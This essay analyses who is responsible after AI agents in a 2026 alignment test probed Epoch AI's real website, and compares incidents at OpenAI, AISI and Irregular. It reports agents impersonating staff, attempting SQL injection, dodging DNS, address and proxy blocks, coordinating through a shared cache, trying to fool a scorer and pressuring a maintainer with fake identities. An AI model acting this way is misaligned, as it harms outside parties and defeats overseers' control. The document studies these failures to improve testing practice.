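# Who is responsible when AI agents in a safety experiment reach a real outside website: Trajectory Labs, Google and Epoch AI

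## What happened in October 2026

In October 2026, AI agents in a safety experiment tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to take part. Trajectory Labs, PBC, a company that tests AI systems, had given the agents an impossible task. The agents searched Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and sent messages posing as its staff. In its incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI described three such events and said the agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs also published a report, in which it identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released weeks earlier.

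The harm seems to have been slight, but the case is hard because three organisations were involved and nothing suggests that any of them asked for an attack. Trajectory Labs wrote the task, Google trained the model and sold access to it, and Epoch AI opened a line of communication to the agents while they were working on its site. Two press accounts supply much of the detail. One is 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home that the news portal Phoenix carried on 17 November. The other is GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, which appeared in Poland a day later.

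### The three organisations

Epoch AI names Trajectory Labs PBC in its report as the party involved. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit in Toronto is also called Trajectory Labs. It has run since January 2025 on money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and it offers events, mentoring and a shared office for about thirty people who work on AI safety. There is no good reason to include the Toronto group in this account. It is a different kind of legal entity, and a shared name in a small field is weak evidence of a connection.

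Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures the progress of AI. It publishes data on models, chips and data centres, and it writes and runs benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for comparing models. It tests Google's models, among others. The agents had therefore reached the website of an organisation that knew a good deal about AI agents, probably far more than the average website owner.

Google, which trains the Gemini models, released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that the model was going first to selected defenders of computer networks under Google's Fairwind Program. According to the headline, those users got it without the usual guardrails. GeekWeek dates the model's premiere to 13 October. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety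 and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the company's blog. Trajectory Labs ran its experiment with safeguards on, so it did not use the unguarded version for network defenders.

### Agents and the limits around them

A language model on its own only turns text into text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of the tools. It puts out a request to use one of them, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as new text, and the model produces its next request on the basis of everything so far. An agent can go through hundreds of these steps without a person looking at any of them. Whoever writes the instructions therefore fixes the goal, and perhaps some limits, but not the route. (Verbs such as "try" and "pose as"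 describe what an agent's steps amount to. They carry no claim about motives.)

Two companies' computers usually share this work. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The loop and the tools run wherever the customer puts them. When one of Trajectory Labs' agents opened a page on Epoch AI's site, the model wrote the text that called for the page, and the request went out over a network connection that Trajectory Labs had arranged.

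Safeguards are the protections that the provider puts on its side of that channel. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes several layers. Google trains the model to refuse certain requests, applies further safeguards at inference time (while the model is producing an answer), and after launch monitors use of the model and takes action against accounts. According to both press accounts, the API safeguards were on during the experiment, but "API safeguards" could mean a filter that checks one request at a time or a review of everything an account has done over a day. An attack by an agent can consist of many small steps that look harmless individually, so the filter might miss an attack that the review would catch. 凤凰网 does not specify which layers were active.

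A sandbox is a customer-side protection, a closed computing environment in which an agent can act without touching real systems. In practice, sandboxes vary a lot in how closed they are. A tester can cut off the internet altogether, allow connections to a short list of addresses, or leave the internet open because the test seems to need it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left the internet open in a test earlier in 2026 so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI wrote on 1 October, before the general release of Argon, that this was one of several such incidents across the sector.

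AISI's test was a cyber evaluation, which tests agents' ability to break into computers. Testers expect attacks in such an evaluation and prepare a target for them. Epoch AI describes the October experiment as an alignment evaluation by a third party. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model stays within what people want and permit, often in a set-up that pushes it to do otherwise. The October task was about mathematics and had no apparent connection to hacking, though an attack was a possible finding.

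### A task with no answer

The task drew on FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks. In October 2025, FrontierMath had 350 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The number may have changed since, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version in June. Each problem has a short final answer, typically a whole number or an exact expression, and a model gets credit for a problem if its answer is correct.

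Such a test works only if the problems and answers stay secret, since a model trained on them could repeat an answer without doing any mathematics. Epoch AI had published only twelve sample problems. The one large exception to the secrecy is OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. This means almost nobody outside Epoch AI can see the "official answer" to a FrontierMath problem. An agent looking for one has few places to search, and the obvious one is Epoch AI.

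Trajectory Labs asked its agents for official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist. The answer key had no entries for these problems, so even an agent that had broken into every computer Epoch AI owns could not have found the answers. Epoch AI also has a collection of unsolved problems, which it introduced in January 2026 and lists in *AI in math*, but a sufficiently good mathematician might one day answer those.

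The correct response was to tell the experimenter that the problems do not exist, but the instructions strongly discouraged this. GeekWeek reports that Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents that they must "NEVER" give up and "NEVER" stop. An agent could still have reported the problem and waited, or kept searching public sources indefinitely. But such an instruction removes the usual point at which a fruitless search ends, and an agent that keeps going has already tried everything easier and failed. According to 凤凰网, Trajectory Labs wanted to see how the agents would behave in this position, particularly whether they would cross safety limits to finish.

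Trajectory Labs also says that it never told the agents to break into a website or to impersonate anyone. That is consistent with the wording above, which told the agents to keep going but did not tell them to attack. The wording does limit what the experiment can show about Argon in ordinary use, because few customers set an impossible task and forbid the model to stop. About 40 agents began to probe Epoch AI's site, but 凤凰网 does not report how many received the task, so those 40 could be all of them or a small minority. The events therefore show that agents under these instructions can behave this way, but not how often they do.

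### The first event, and who noticed it

The first event took place on Epoch AI's real website. The agents looked for sensitive material, including administrators' passwords and logs of benchmark evaluations. The logs make sense as a target for the agents' task, because they may well contain the benchmark problems and expected answers. The passwords would have given access to much more. Epoch AI's title refers to attempted exploits. An exploit is an input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not intend, so reading a public web page, even thousands of times, is not an exploit. The agents were trying to reach material that was not public.

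Epoch AI noticed unusual activity and set up what it called an "agent hotline", through which the agents could write to its staff. From the replies, staff learned more about what the agents were after. Some agents wrote under the names of real Epoch AI employees, and others claimed to be engineers and asked for information about the benchmark.

Over the next three hours, 凤凰网 reports, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, the most quoted numbers in the story. The requests averaged a little over three a second, or about 900 for each agent if all 40 were active. That is more than a person could keep up by hand but modest traffic for a public web server, and the article mentions no outage. The requests went to an interface that "researchers" had set up beforehand, though the article does not make clear whether these were Epoch AI's researchers or Trajectory Labs'. If the interface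 was part of the hotline, much of the traffic went to a place that Epoch AI had made for it. Either way, 36,411 is not a count of attacks. The agents sent the 487 messages once a channel was open to them, so nobody can tell from the number how many agents would have found another way to write to the staff.

The next morning Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the unauthorised attacks. Epoch AI had already noticed that something was wrong. It also seems to have worked out that its visitors were AI agents, since it had responded with a hotline for agents. It may not have known whose agents they were until that morning.

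It is still unclear when Trajectory Labs noticed the attacks. 凤凰网 gives only the time of the company's message to Epoch AI, which could have been hours later. The agents may have run overnight with nobody watching until a member of staff found the attacks in the records in the morning, which would point to a lack of monitoring. Or someone at the company may have seen the attacks that evening, and it took until morning to work out what had happened and whom to contact, which would point to a delay in giving notice. The press account fits either version. It is also unclear from that account whether the agents carried on between the end of the three hours and the morning.

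None of these events has an exact date. Trajectory Labs later advised other testers to use fully closed sandboxes even for publicly released models, which suggests that it was using the publicly released version of Argon. If so, the first event happened no earlier than 13 October, and everything up to the end of the tests took less than three weeks.

### The copy of the site and the last round

The two organisations talked and agreed that the tests would leave the real website alone and continue on a local copy. This duplicate runs on machines under the tester's control, so an agent can attack it without affecting the original. From then on, Epoch AI knew that the experiment was continuing, which it had not known on the first night. As far as the press accounts go, it had agreed only to a test that stayed on the copy.

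The agents got around successive restrictions that Trajectory Labs placed on their access, and they shared information with one another about how to do so. As a result, some of them reached Epoch AI's real site again, more than once. A copy of a website is part of a sandbox only if the machines the agents run on cannot reach the original, and these machines evidently could.

Some agents appear to have returned to the real site deliberately. 凤凰网 reports that they identified the site in front of them as a copy and then went looking for the real one. That detail presumably comes from Trajectory Labs' records of the agents' steps, but the article does not quote them, so an outsider cannot judge how explicit the records are. A copied page may still contain links to the original, so an agent could have strayed there without evading anything. But that explanation fits poorly with what happened next,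 when Trajectory Labs closed one route to the site and agents arrived by another.

For the last round, Trajectory Labs moved the agents to an environment with no internet connection. The agents tried to switch off a simulated control on network access, which would not have connected them to anything. This is probably the cleanest observation in the series, because the same kind of behaviour recurred where it could not reach anybody outside. GeekWeek reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. The company has since acknowledged faults in its procedures.

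The press describes three stages (the real site, the copy and the closed environment), and Epoch AI counts three events. If the closed environment had no outside connection, the events cannot match the stages one to one, because agents inside it could not have probed Epoch AI's site. More likely, the first night was one event and the other two both happened during the period of the copy, when agents returned to the real site. The three events may not have been alike. In its summary, Epoch AI attributes probing and impersonation to the three together, while the press places the impersonation on the first night and describes the later contacts mostly as agents regaining access to the site's pages.

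### How firm the account is

Agents in a Trajectory Labs test probed Epoch AI's real website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI could see what reached its website, while Trajectory Labs could see what it had asked its agents to do and each step they took. Their reports support each other on the events both could observe, including these central facts. Since both organisations have published them, and Trajectory Labs had every reason to wish they were untrue, there is no serious doubt that the incident took place.

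Other facts could come only from Trajectory Labs. A website's owner cannot see the instructions behind a visit, so the company is the original source for the impossible task, the order never to stop, the state of the safeguards and the absence of any instruction to attack, even when others repeat these claims. It is also the source for the number of agents, because forty agents on one connection can look like a single busy visitor and one agent can look like several. Some of these statements are more credible because they reflect badly on the company. A tester that wanted to blame the model would probably not have volunteered that it had ordered the agents never to give up. The denial that anyone told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone, however, serves the company's interest. Checking it would require the full text of the instructions and the agents' records.

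The source of the request and message counts is harder to identify. Either side could have logged them, and 凤凰网 does not say whose logs they come from. The counts are exact enough to have come from a real log, but they are best treated as one party's figures until the other party's records are known to match.

Epoch AI, by contrast, has the evidence to judge whether there was a data breach, because it knows which of its data are private and its servers keep a record of what was sent out. It also had little to gain from playing the matter down, since it chose to publish a report with attempted exploits in the title. 凤凰网 describes an agent that obtained credentials and used them to open a page, but this happened on a deliberately vulnerable version of the site, so it doesn't contradict the finding that no private data left the real one. That finding still depends on the quality of the logs,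 since Epoch AI can only rule out access that its systems would have recorded.

The model's identity is the least well supported of the important facts. GeekWeek reports that Epoch AI said it did not independently verify which models took part. It could hardly have done so from its side, because nothing in the address and request that a web server receives proves which model wrote the request. Even if an agent had named its own model, that would prove little, especially since these agents were giving false names. The claim that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, with Google's safeguards on, therefore rests on Trajectory Labs' statement. That statement is very probably true, because the company chose the model itself and it would be strange to get this wrong or invent it about a firm of Google's size. But any conclusion about Google's part in the events depends on it, and Google is the party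 that could confirm it, by comparing the times of the attacks with its own records of the account Trajectory Labs used.

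## What "responsible" means, and whether the agents themselves can be

An organisation can be responsible for the October events in one sense of the word and not in another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using an invented sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of the ship, got drunk every night and lost it. He insisted that winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and a court held him responsible for the loss of life. In Hart's terms:

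- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. A storm can have it, so it implies no fault.
- Role responsibility means having duties that come with a position or a task. The captain had it before the ship left port.
- Capacity responsibility means being able to understand what one is doing and what the rules require, and to act accordingly. The doctors were judging this.
- Liability responsibility means being open to blame, punishment or a demand for payment. Blame is the moral form. Legal liability depends on what the law of a given place requires, and it can exist without blame.

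It helps to add a fifth sense, answerability, the duty to explain what happened and put it right. This duty can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. After a derailment that nobody could have prevented, passengers still expect the railway to find the cause and tell them.

Google took on role responsibility when it began selling access to Argon. It lists account monitoring among its safeguards, so customers and outsiders can reasonably expect it to monitor accounts. Google has this duty whether or not it neglected it in October. Epoch AI opened the hotline, so it has some causal responsibility for the messages its staff received, but opening a channel to intruders is not in itself a fault.

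Trajectory Labs has both causal and role responsibility, and it has partly answered for the events. According to 凤凰网, it admitted that it experimented without the consent of the organisation its agents attacked, relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards and added none of its own. It has begun to draft safety standards for such experiments. The admission is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle how much blame the company deserves, since an apology can come from a careful company that had an accident or a careless one that wants to end the discussion.

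### The argument that nobody is to blame

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the attack itself was nobody's fault. The argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody told the agents to break into the website or to impersonate its staff.
2. Nobody could have predicted the exact acts, such as which agent would write under which employee's name.
3. A party is to blame for an act only if it intended the act or could have predicted it.
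4. The agents are not the kind of thing that can be to blame.

If all four hold, there was an attempted break-in and nobody to blame for it.

The first premise is probably true, but it excuses Trajectory Labs less than it seems to, because an experimenter who tests whether agents will cross safety limits has at least considered that they might.

The bigger problem is that the second and third premises use "predict" in different ways. Nobody could have predicted the exact acts, but blame doesn't require that. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day can't predict which neighbour's barn will catch fire, but is still to blame when one does. The third premise becomes plausible if it requires only that a party could have predicted this kind of outcome. But then the second premise must mean that nobody could have predicted this kind of outcome, and whether that is true depends on what Trajectory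 Labs knew in October.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how the machine will behave and can control it. With a learning machine, the maker or operator may lack that knowledge and control, because the machine's behaviour comes from experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can simply read off what a neural network has learned. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Society would have to give the machines up, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional concepts of responsibility could not close.

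Much of this describes Argon well. No engineer at Google wrote a rule about impersonating the staff of research organisations, and no one at Trajectory Labs could have predicted the agents' next hundred steps. Matthias was thinking mostly of machines that keep learning while in use, whereas companies that sell a model through an API usually keep the model itself fixed. His argument still applies, because it depends only on the machine's behaviour being unpredictable, and a fixed model can still surprise its users over a long run of steps.

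Matthias's critics reply that he looks for fault at the wrong moment. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the others is indirect and falls on the people who designed, made or regulated a machine that was riskier than it should have been. Applied to October, this shifts attention from when an agent signed a message with a false name to when somebody started the experiment. Trajectory Labs chose the impossible task, the order never to stop and the connection to the internet. It had full control over those choices, even if it had little over what followed.

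The critics seem right about this case, but the blame they assign, for creating a risk, is blame for carelessness. A human employee who posed as a member of Epoch AI's staff to get benchmark answers would be guilty of deception, which is worse. In October there were deceptive messages but, as far as anyone knows, no human deceiver. People who feel that some blame is missing are noticing a real difference in the kind of fault, but a party can still be seriously at fault for carelessness.

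### Many hands

Blame can also disappear when it is spread across so many contributors that none seems to hold much. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected placing all the responsibility on the person at the top. He also rejected assigning it to the group as a whole, which tends to leave no individual accountable. Instead, he proposed asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

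Agents add hands. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave in a live laboratory set-up. In one case an agent wiped out its owner's mail server because somebody other than the owner had asked for help in keeping a secret. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault, and they name five candidates:

- the person who made the request
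- the agent
- the owner, who had not set up access controls
- the developers of the software that gave the agent free use of a command line
- the company that trained the model

They leave the question open. The October case is simpler in one respect, because Trajectory Labs made the request and was also in the owner's position, with control over what the agents could reach.

Shapira and colleagues also warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's actions set off another's. This happened in October too, when one agent passed on a way around a restriction and another used it to obtain credentials. Trajectory Labs ran both agents, so working out which of them started it would help explain the events but would not shift responsibility from one organisation to another.

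When several parties cause a harm together, that alone does not reduce any one party's responsibility. Suppose a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and a nurse fails to check it. The pharmacist was as careless as if the nurse had caught the mistake, and the pharmacist's earlier mistake does not make the nurse's lapse any smaller. Robert Nozick made the general point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he objected to treating responsibility as a bucket that holds less for one person once another has taken some out. The bucket picture probably comes from compensation, which is a fixed sum that parties have to divide. So if Google's safeguards should have stopped the agents, Google is at fault, but Trajectory Labs is no less at fault for starting them. A second party does affect the first's responsibility when it changes what the first could reasonably do. A firm promise from Google that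 the safeguards would block any attack might have excused Trajectory Labs for relying on them to some extent, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google made one.

When several organizations are involved, it is harder for outsiders to see who is at fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, Google last. Anyone following the news could easily have counted four unrelated model failures and missed that the same firm had run all the tests.

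### One company in both roles

Most of these parties were absent from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems find and exploit flaws in software. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, according to *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026). The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also accessed accounts on four other services.

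*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks by mistake, whereas Trajectory Labs did so deliberately in October.

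OpenAI both trained the models and ran the experiment, so there is no responsibility to divide between experimenter and provider. Someone could still argue that nobody is to blame, since the published accounts describe no order to attack Hugging Face, so that argument doesn't depend on several organisations being involved. Responsibility could also be spread among people within OpenAI, because different people may have trained the models, assigned the tasks and built the environment. But Hugging Face at least knew which company to ask for an explanation, whereas Epoch AI has two to ask, and either could say the other is responsible.

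One drawback of having everything in one place is that the party that owes the explanation also holds nearly all the evidence about its agents. OpenAI dealt with this partly by letting the three investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Their work changed the account of the agents' aims. Gil reports OpenAI's early view that the models were after the benchmark's answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair were outside the investigators' remit, so we have a good account of what the agents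 did but a much thinner one of the company's decisions, which matter more for blame.

### Could the agents be to blame?

The July transcripts are also relevant to the fourth premise, that agents cannot be to blame. To be blameworthy, an agent would have to understand what it was doing and why that was wrong, and be able to act on that understanding. It would also have to persist as an individual that could answer for the act afterwards.

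The evidence that the agents understood what they were doing is stronger than one might expect. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they believed it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main phase of the attack joined quickly. A human who had written such reasoning down could not plead ignorance, but it is less clear what the reasoning shows about a language model. A model trained on human writing has seen many break-ins described as unethical, and it can use the word correctly without it affecting what the model does next. The October evidence is weaker still. Messages in the names of real employees show some skill at producing what staff might believe, but a system could have that skill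 without understanding why deception is wrong.

The last condition is harder for present agents to meet. An agent is one run of a model, and when the run ends, no agent is left to regret the damage or repair it. The model remains, but all the October agents reportedly ran on the same one, including any that did nothing objectionable. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the July incident and restricted access to it. That makes sense as a precaution, much as a manufacturer withdraws a faulty product, though it looks a little like imprisonment. An agent can produce an explanation if asked, but it cannot pay Epoch AI for lost staff time or commit the next version of Gemini to behaving better, whereas Google can at least retrain the model.

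So present agents are very probably not blameworthy, though the doubt about whether they understand what they do could shrink as evidence of this sort accumulates. Shapira and colleagues avoid the issue by using "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, and make no claim about moral agency. The issue matters little in the October case, because any blame the agents deserved would be added to everyone else's, just as the nurse's lapse does not excuse the pharmacist. An employer who gives a worker reckless orders is still at fault even if the worker should have refused.

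### "Rogue" agents

Headlines about these incidents often say that agents have "gone rogue", and several writers object to the phrase. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it lets companies such as OpenAI escape blame, and Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) also denies that agents go rogue. Hof (2026) titles a piece *More agents go rogue* but concludes that humans have to take charge and that blaming "faceless agents" is too easy.

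They have a point. "Gemini agents went rogue" leaves out whoever wrote that the agents must never stop and whoever decided to let them reach the internet. It also suggests that the agents disobeyed their instructions, when they were very persistently pursuing the task they had been given.

Higgins goes further, saying that AI cannot take independent actions and that the so-called rogue acts were unexpected but not restricted. Higgins was writing about other OpenAI incidents, in which agents reached government databases, and "not restricted" may be accurate for those. It does not fit October, when agents found another route to the real website after Trajectory Labs blocked one, or July, when the environment was meant to be closed.

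The opposing view, that the model's own conduct matters, deserves more credit than these critics give it. Nobody prompted the October agents to impersonate anyone, but they did, and that was one cause of what happened to Epoch AI. Irregular's tests show most clearly that conduct matters. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm invented a company name for a simulated target, and the name turned out to match a real domain. The models had internet access. In the vast majority of runs they attacked only the simulated target, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being instructed to. Irregular's mistakes made those attempts possible, but they cannot fully explain why only a few runs went outside, because the same mistakes were present in every run.

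The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar position on its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had disabled some safety filters as well as leaving internet access open. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the institute accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but said that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated. A tester has an obvious interest in emphasising that it was surprised, but the two statements are compatible, and both could be true of Trajectory Labs.

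A model's unprompted conduct is also evidence about the model. October could provide better evidence than AISI's test did because Google's safeguards were on, so the agents were closer to what an ordinary customer gets. But the press accounts lack a comparison. Trajectory Labs could provide one by giving the same impossible task to Argon and to other models in a closed environment, with and without the order never to stop. If the attacks mostly vanish without the order, the wording of the task was a major cause. If Argon attacks anyway and other models rarely do, Google's training is the likelier cause.

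## What the experimenter controlled and could foresee

Before the first event, Trajectory Labs chose the task, the wording of the instructions, the number of agents, what their machines could connect to, and how far to rely on Google's safeguards. After the first event, it decided to continue. Judging each choice fairly means comparing the risk it added with what the experiment would have lost under a safer choice, given what the company could have known at the time.

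### The task, the instructions and the number of agents

Setting an impossible task is a legitimate way to test alignment. A model that can solve the problem never has to choose between failing and cheating, so a tester who wants to observe that choice needs a task that can't be solved honestly. A merely difficult task would have worked less well, because some agents would have solved it and nobody could tell whether the rest had run out of honest options.

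The choice of whose answers to ask for was a bigger problem than the task's impossibility. FrontierMath's official answers belong to Epoch AI, so Trajectory Labs could have identified the likely target before starting any agents. It could instead have invented a benchmark and an organisation to own it, and hosted that organisation's website itself. This would have made the test somewhat less realistic, because Argon has presumably seen a lot of text about FrontierMath and would have seen none about the invented benchmark. An invented name can also match a real one by accident. Irregular normally checks its fictional company names against real ones, but it still missed the little-known domain that its models then attacked. Such a match does no harm on a network with no outside connection.

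The instruction never to give up or stop added to the risk. Trajectory Labs could have given it to only half the agents, though that would have required more runs. It could also have kept the instruction and set a limit in the program that runs the agent's loop, which can end a run after an hour or two hundred steps, whatever the model writes. People in the field were already discussing stop conditions. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reported on 5 August that OpenAI would review them, along with requests for internet access, in its higher-risk outside tests.

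The experimenter could also easily have added a sentence telling the agents to stay off Epoch AI's private systems. Neither press account mentions such an instruction. It would have made the experiment safer, and also better, because an agent that breaks an explicit rule has clearly crossed a limit.

Running about 40 agents turned a small risk into a large one. If each agent independently has a probability p of attacking an outside site, the chance that at least one of 40 does so is 1 − (1 − p)^40, which is about 33% for p = 1% and 70% for p = 3%. The October agents were not independent, which probably raised the risk further. 凤凰网 reports that they turned a package cache, a store of downloaded software components, into something like a message board and used it to share ways around restrictions. Trajectory Labs could have started with three or four agents, each with its own cache, and read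 the records before adding more. I would guess this would have taken a day or two. The company would also have lost its observations of agents helping one another, which are interesting but were not needed to find out whether an agent would cross a limit.

### The open connection

The agents could not have affected Epoch AI without internet access. Their task required something to search, but Trajectory Labs could have supplied stored copies of public web pages, including Epoch AI's. Building such a collection takes work, and an agent may notice the gaps in it.

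After the first event the company did supply a local copy of Epoch AI's site, but it left the wider connection open and tried to close off the real site alone. 凤凰网's account shows how the agents got past each barrier:

1. A computer finds a website by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. A redirect was supposed to keep the agents away from the real site at this step. They found the site's numerical address and connected to it directly, so the redirect never came into play.
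2. Trajectory Labs blocked that address. The agents switched to another one and regained access to the pages.
3. The company then changed its proxy, the machine that relays the agents' traffic, to refuse direct connections to Epoch AI's site. One agent found an outside web-reading service, which fetched the content for it.

Each of these barriers is a blocklist, which permits everything the tester hasn't thought to forbid, so an agent needs only one route that the tester missed. An allowlist, which refuses everything except a few named addresses, would have stopped all three of these routes unless the reading service was on it. It would have hindered the experiment very little, because by this stage the site under test was on a local machine and the agents needed few outside addresses, perhaps none.

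### Safeguards and monitoring

Trajectory Labs admits that it relied on Google's safeguards alone. This was a flaw in reasoning as well as a lack of caution. The experiment tested whether Argon would cross safety limits with those safeguards on, so the company could not count on them to protect outsiders when they were part of what it was testing. It could have added a second barrier outside the model without turning off Google's safeguards or affecting the measurement.

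Live monitoring would also have taken little effort. Neither press account mentions anything that halted the agents automatically. The agents reportedly averaged more than three requests a second, so a program that paused the experiment at the thousandth request would have done so in about five minutes. A better program would also have checked what the requests contained. The agents tried SQL injection, which means typing a database command into a field meant for ordinary text in the hope that the website will run it. Security software has long scanned for such commands, and the company could have run it on its own outgoing traffic.

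Monitoring does have a drawback in an alignment evaluation, because a tester who pauses a run at the first suspicious step doesn't learn how far the agent would have gone. That is a good reason to let agents continue in a closed environment, where going further hurts nobody.

### The AI Security Institute's test in July

The closest comparison is AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026, which compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs in total. It left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block misuse for hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of them, and none needed to do so to reach outside websites,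 because the internet connection was open.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public offers of help for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

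The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) went outside the test. None of the 44 runs with the other five models did. These rates are rough, partly because later agents built on what earlier ones had left. But even a 3% rate gives roughly a 70% chance of at least one attack among 40 independent agents.

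A mistake in AISI's prompt also led some agents to believe that their tasks had no solution within the intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though some agents went outside that scope even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions.

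AISI took up to three days to notice the activity, which began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, faulted the lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice. These judgements are largely compatible. An open connection and disabled filters were common in such tests, as AISI says, and there was a reason for both. But neither required AISI to leave the agents unwatched, and it concedes that it had no monitoring built to follow the evaluation as it ran. It also concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models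 and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Martin seems right about supervision, and Hobbhahn's defence of the design is plausible for July. The same defence would be much weaker for a test in October, because by then testers knew what had happened to AISI.

AISI later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, and they more often said that they were being tested. If Argon resembles Mythos 5 in this respect, a reminder that Epoch AI was a real organisation would not have been enough, and Trajectory Labs needed a barrier that did not depend on the model's judgement. An outright prohibition might work better than a reminder, but the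 replay does not show that it would.

### What was public before the first event

By 13 October, the earliest likely date of the first event, a company in the business of testing agents had access to the following:

- 5 August: AISI's account of its July test was public. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, linked to it that day with the comment "It happened again."
- 18 August: Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter on AI safety, recalled that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.
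- 26 August: Wijk and colleagues published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, with its evidence about impossible tasks and about agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.
- 1 September: Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, argued that the Hugging Face attack should make all companies rethink how they secure agents.
- 19 September: Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. According to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026), it had used public information and guessed credentials.
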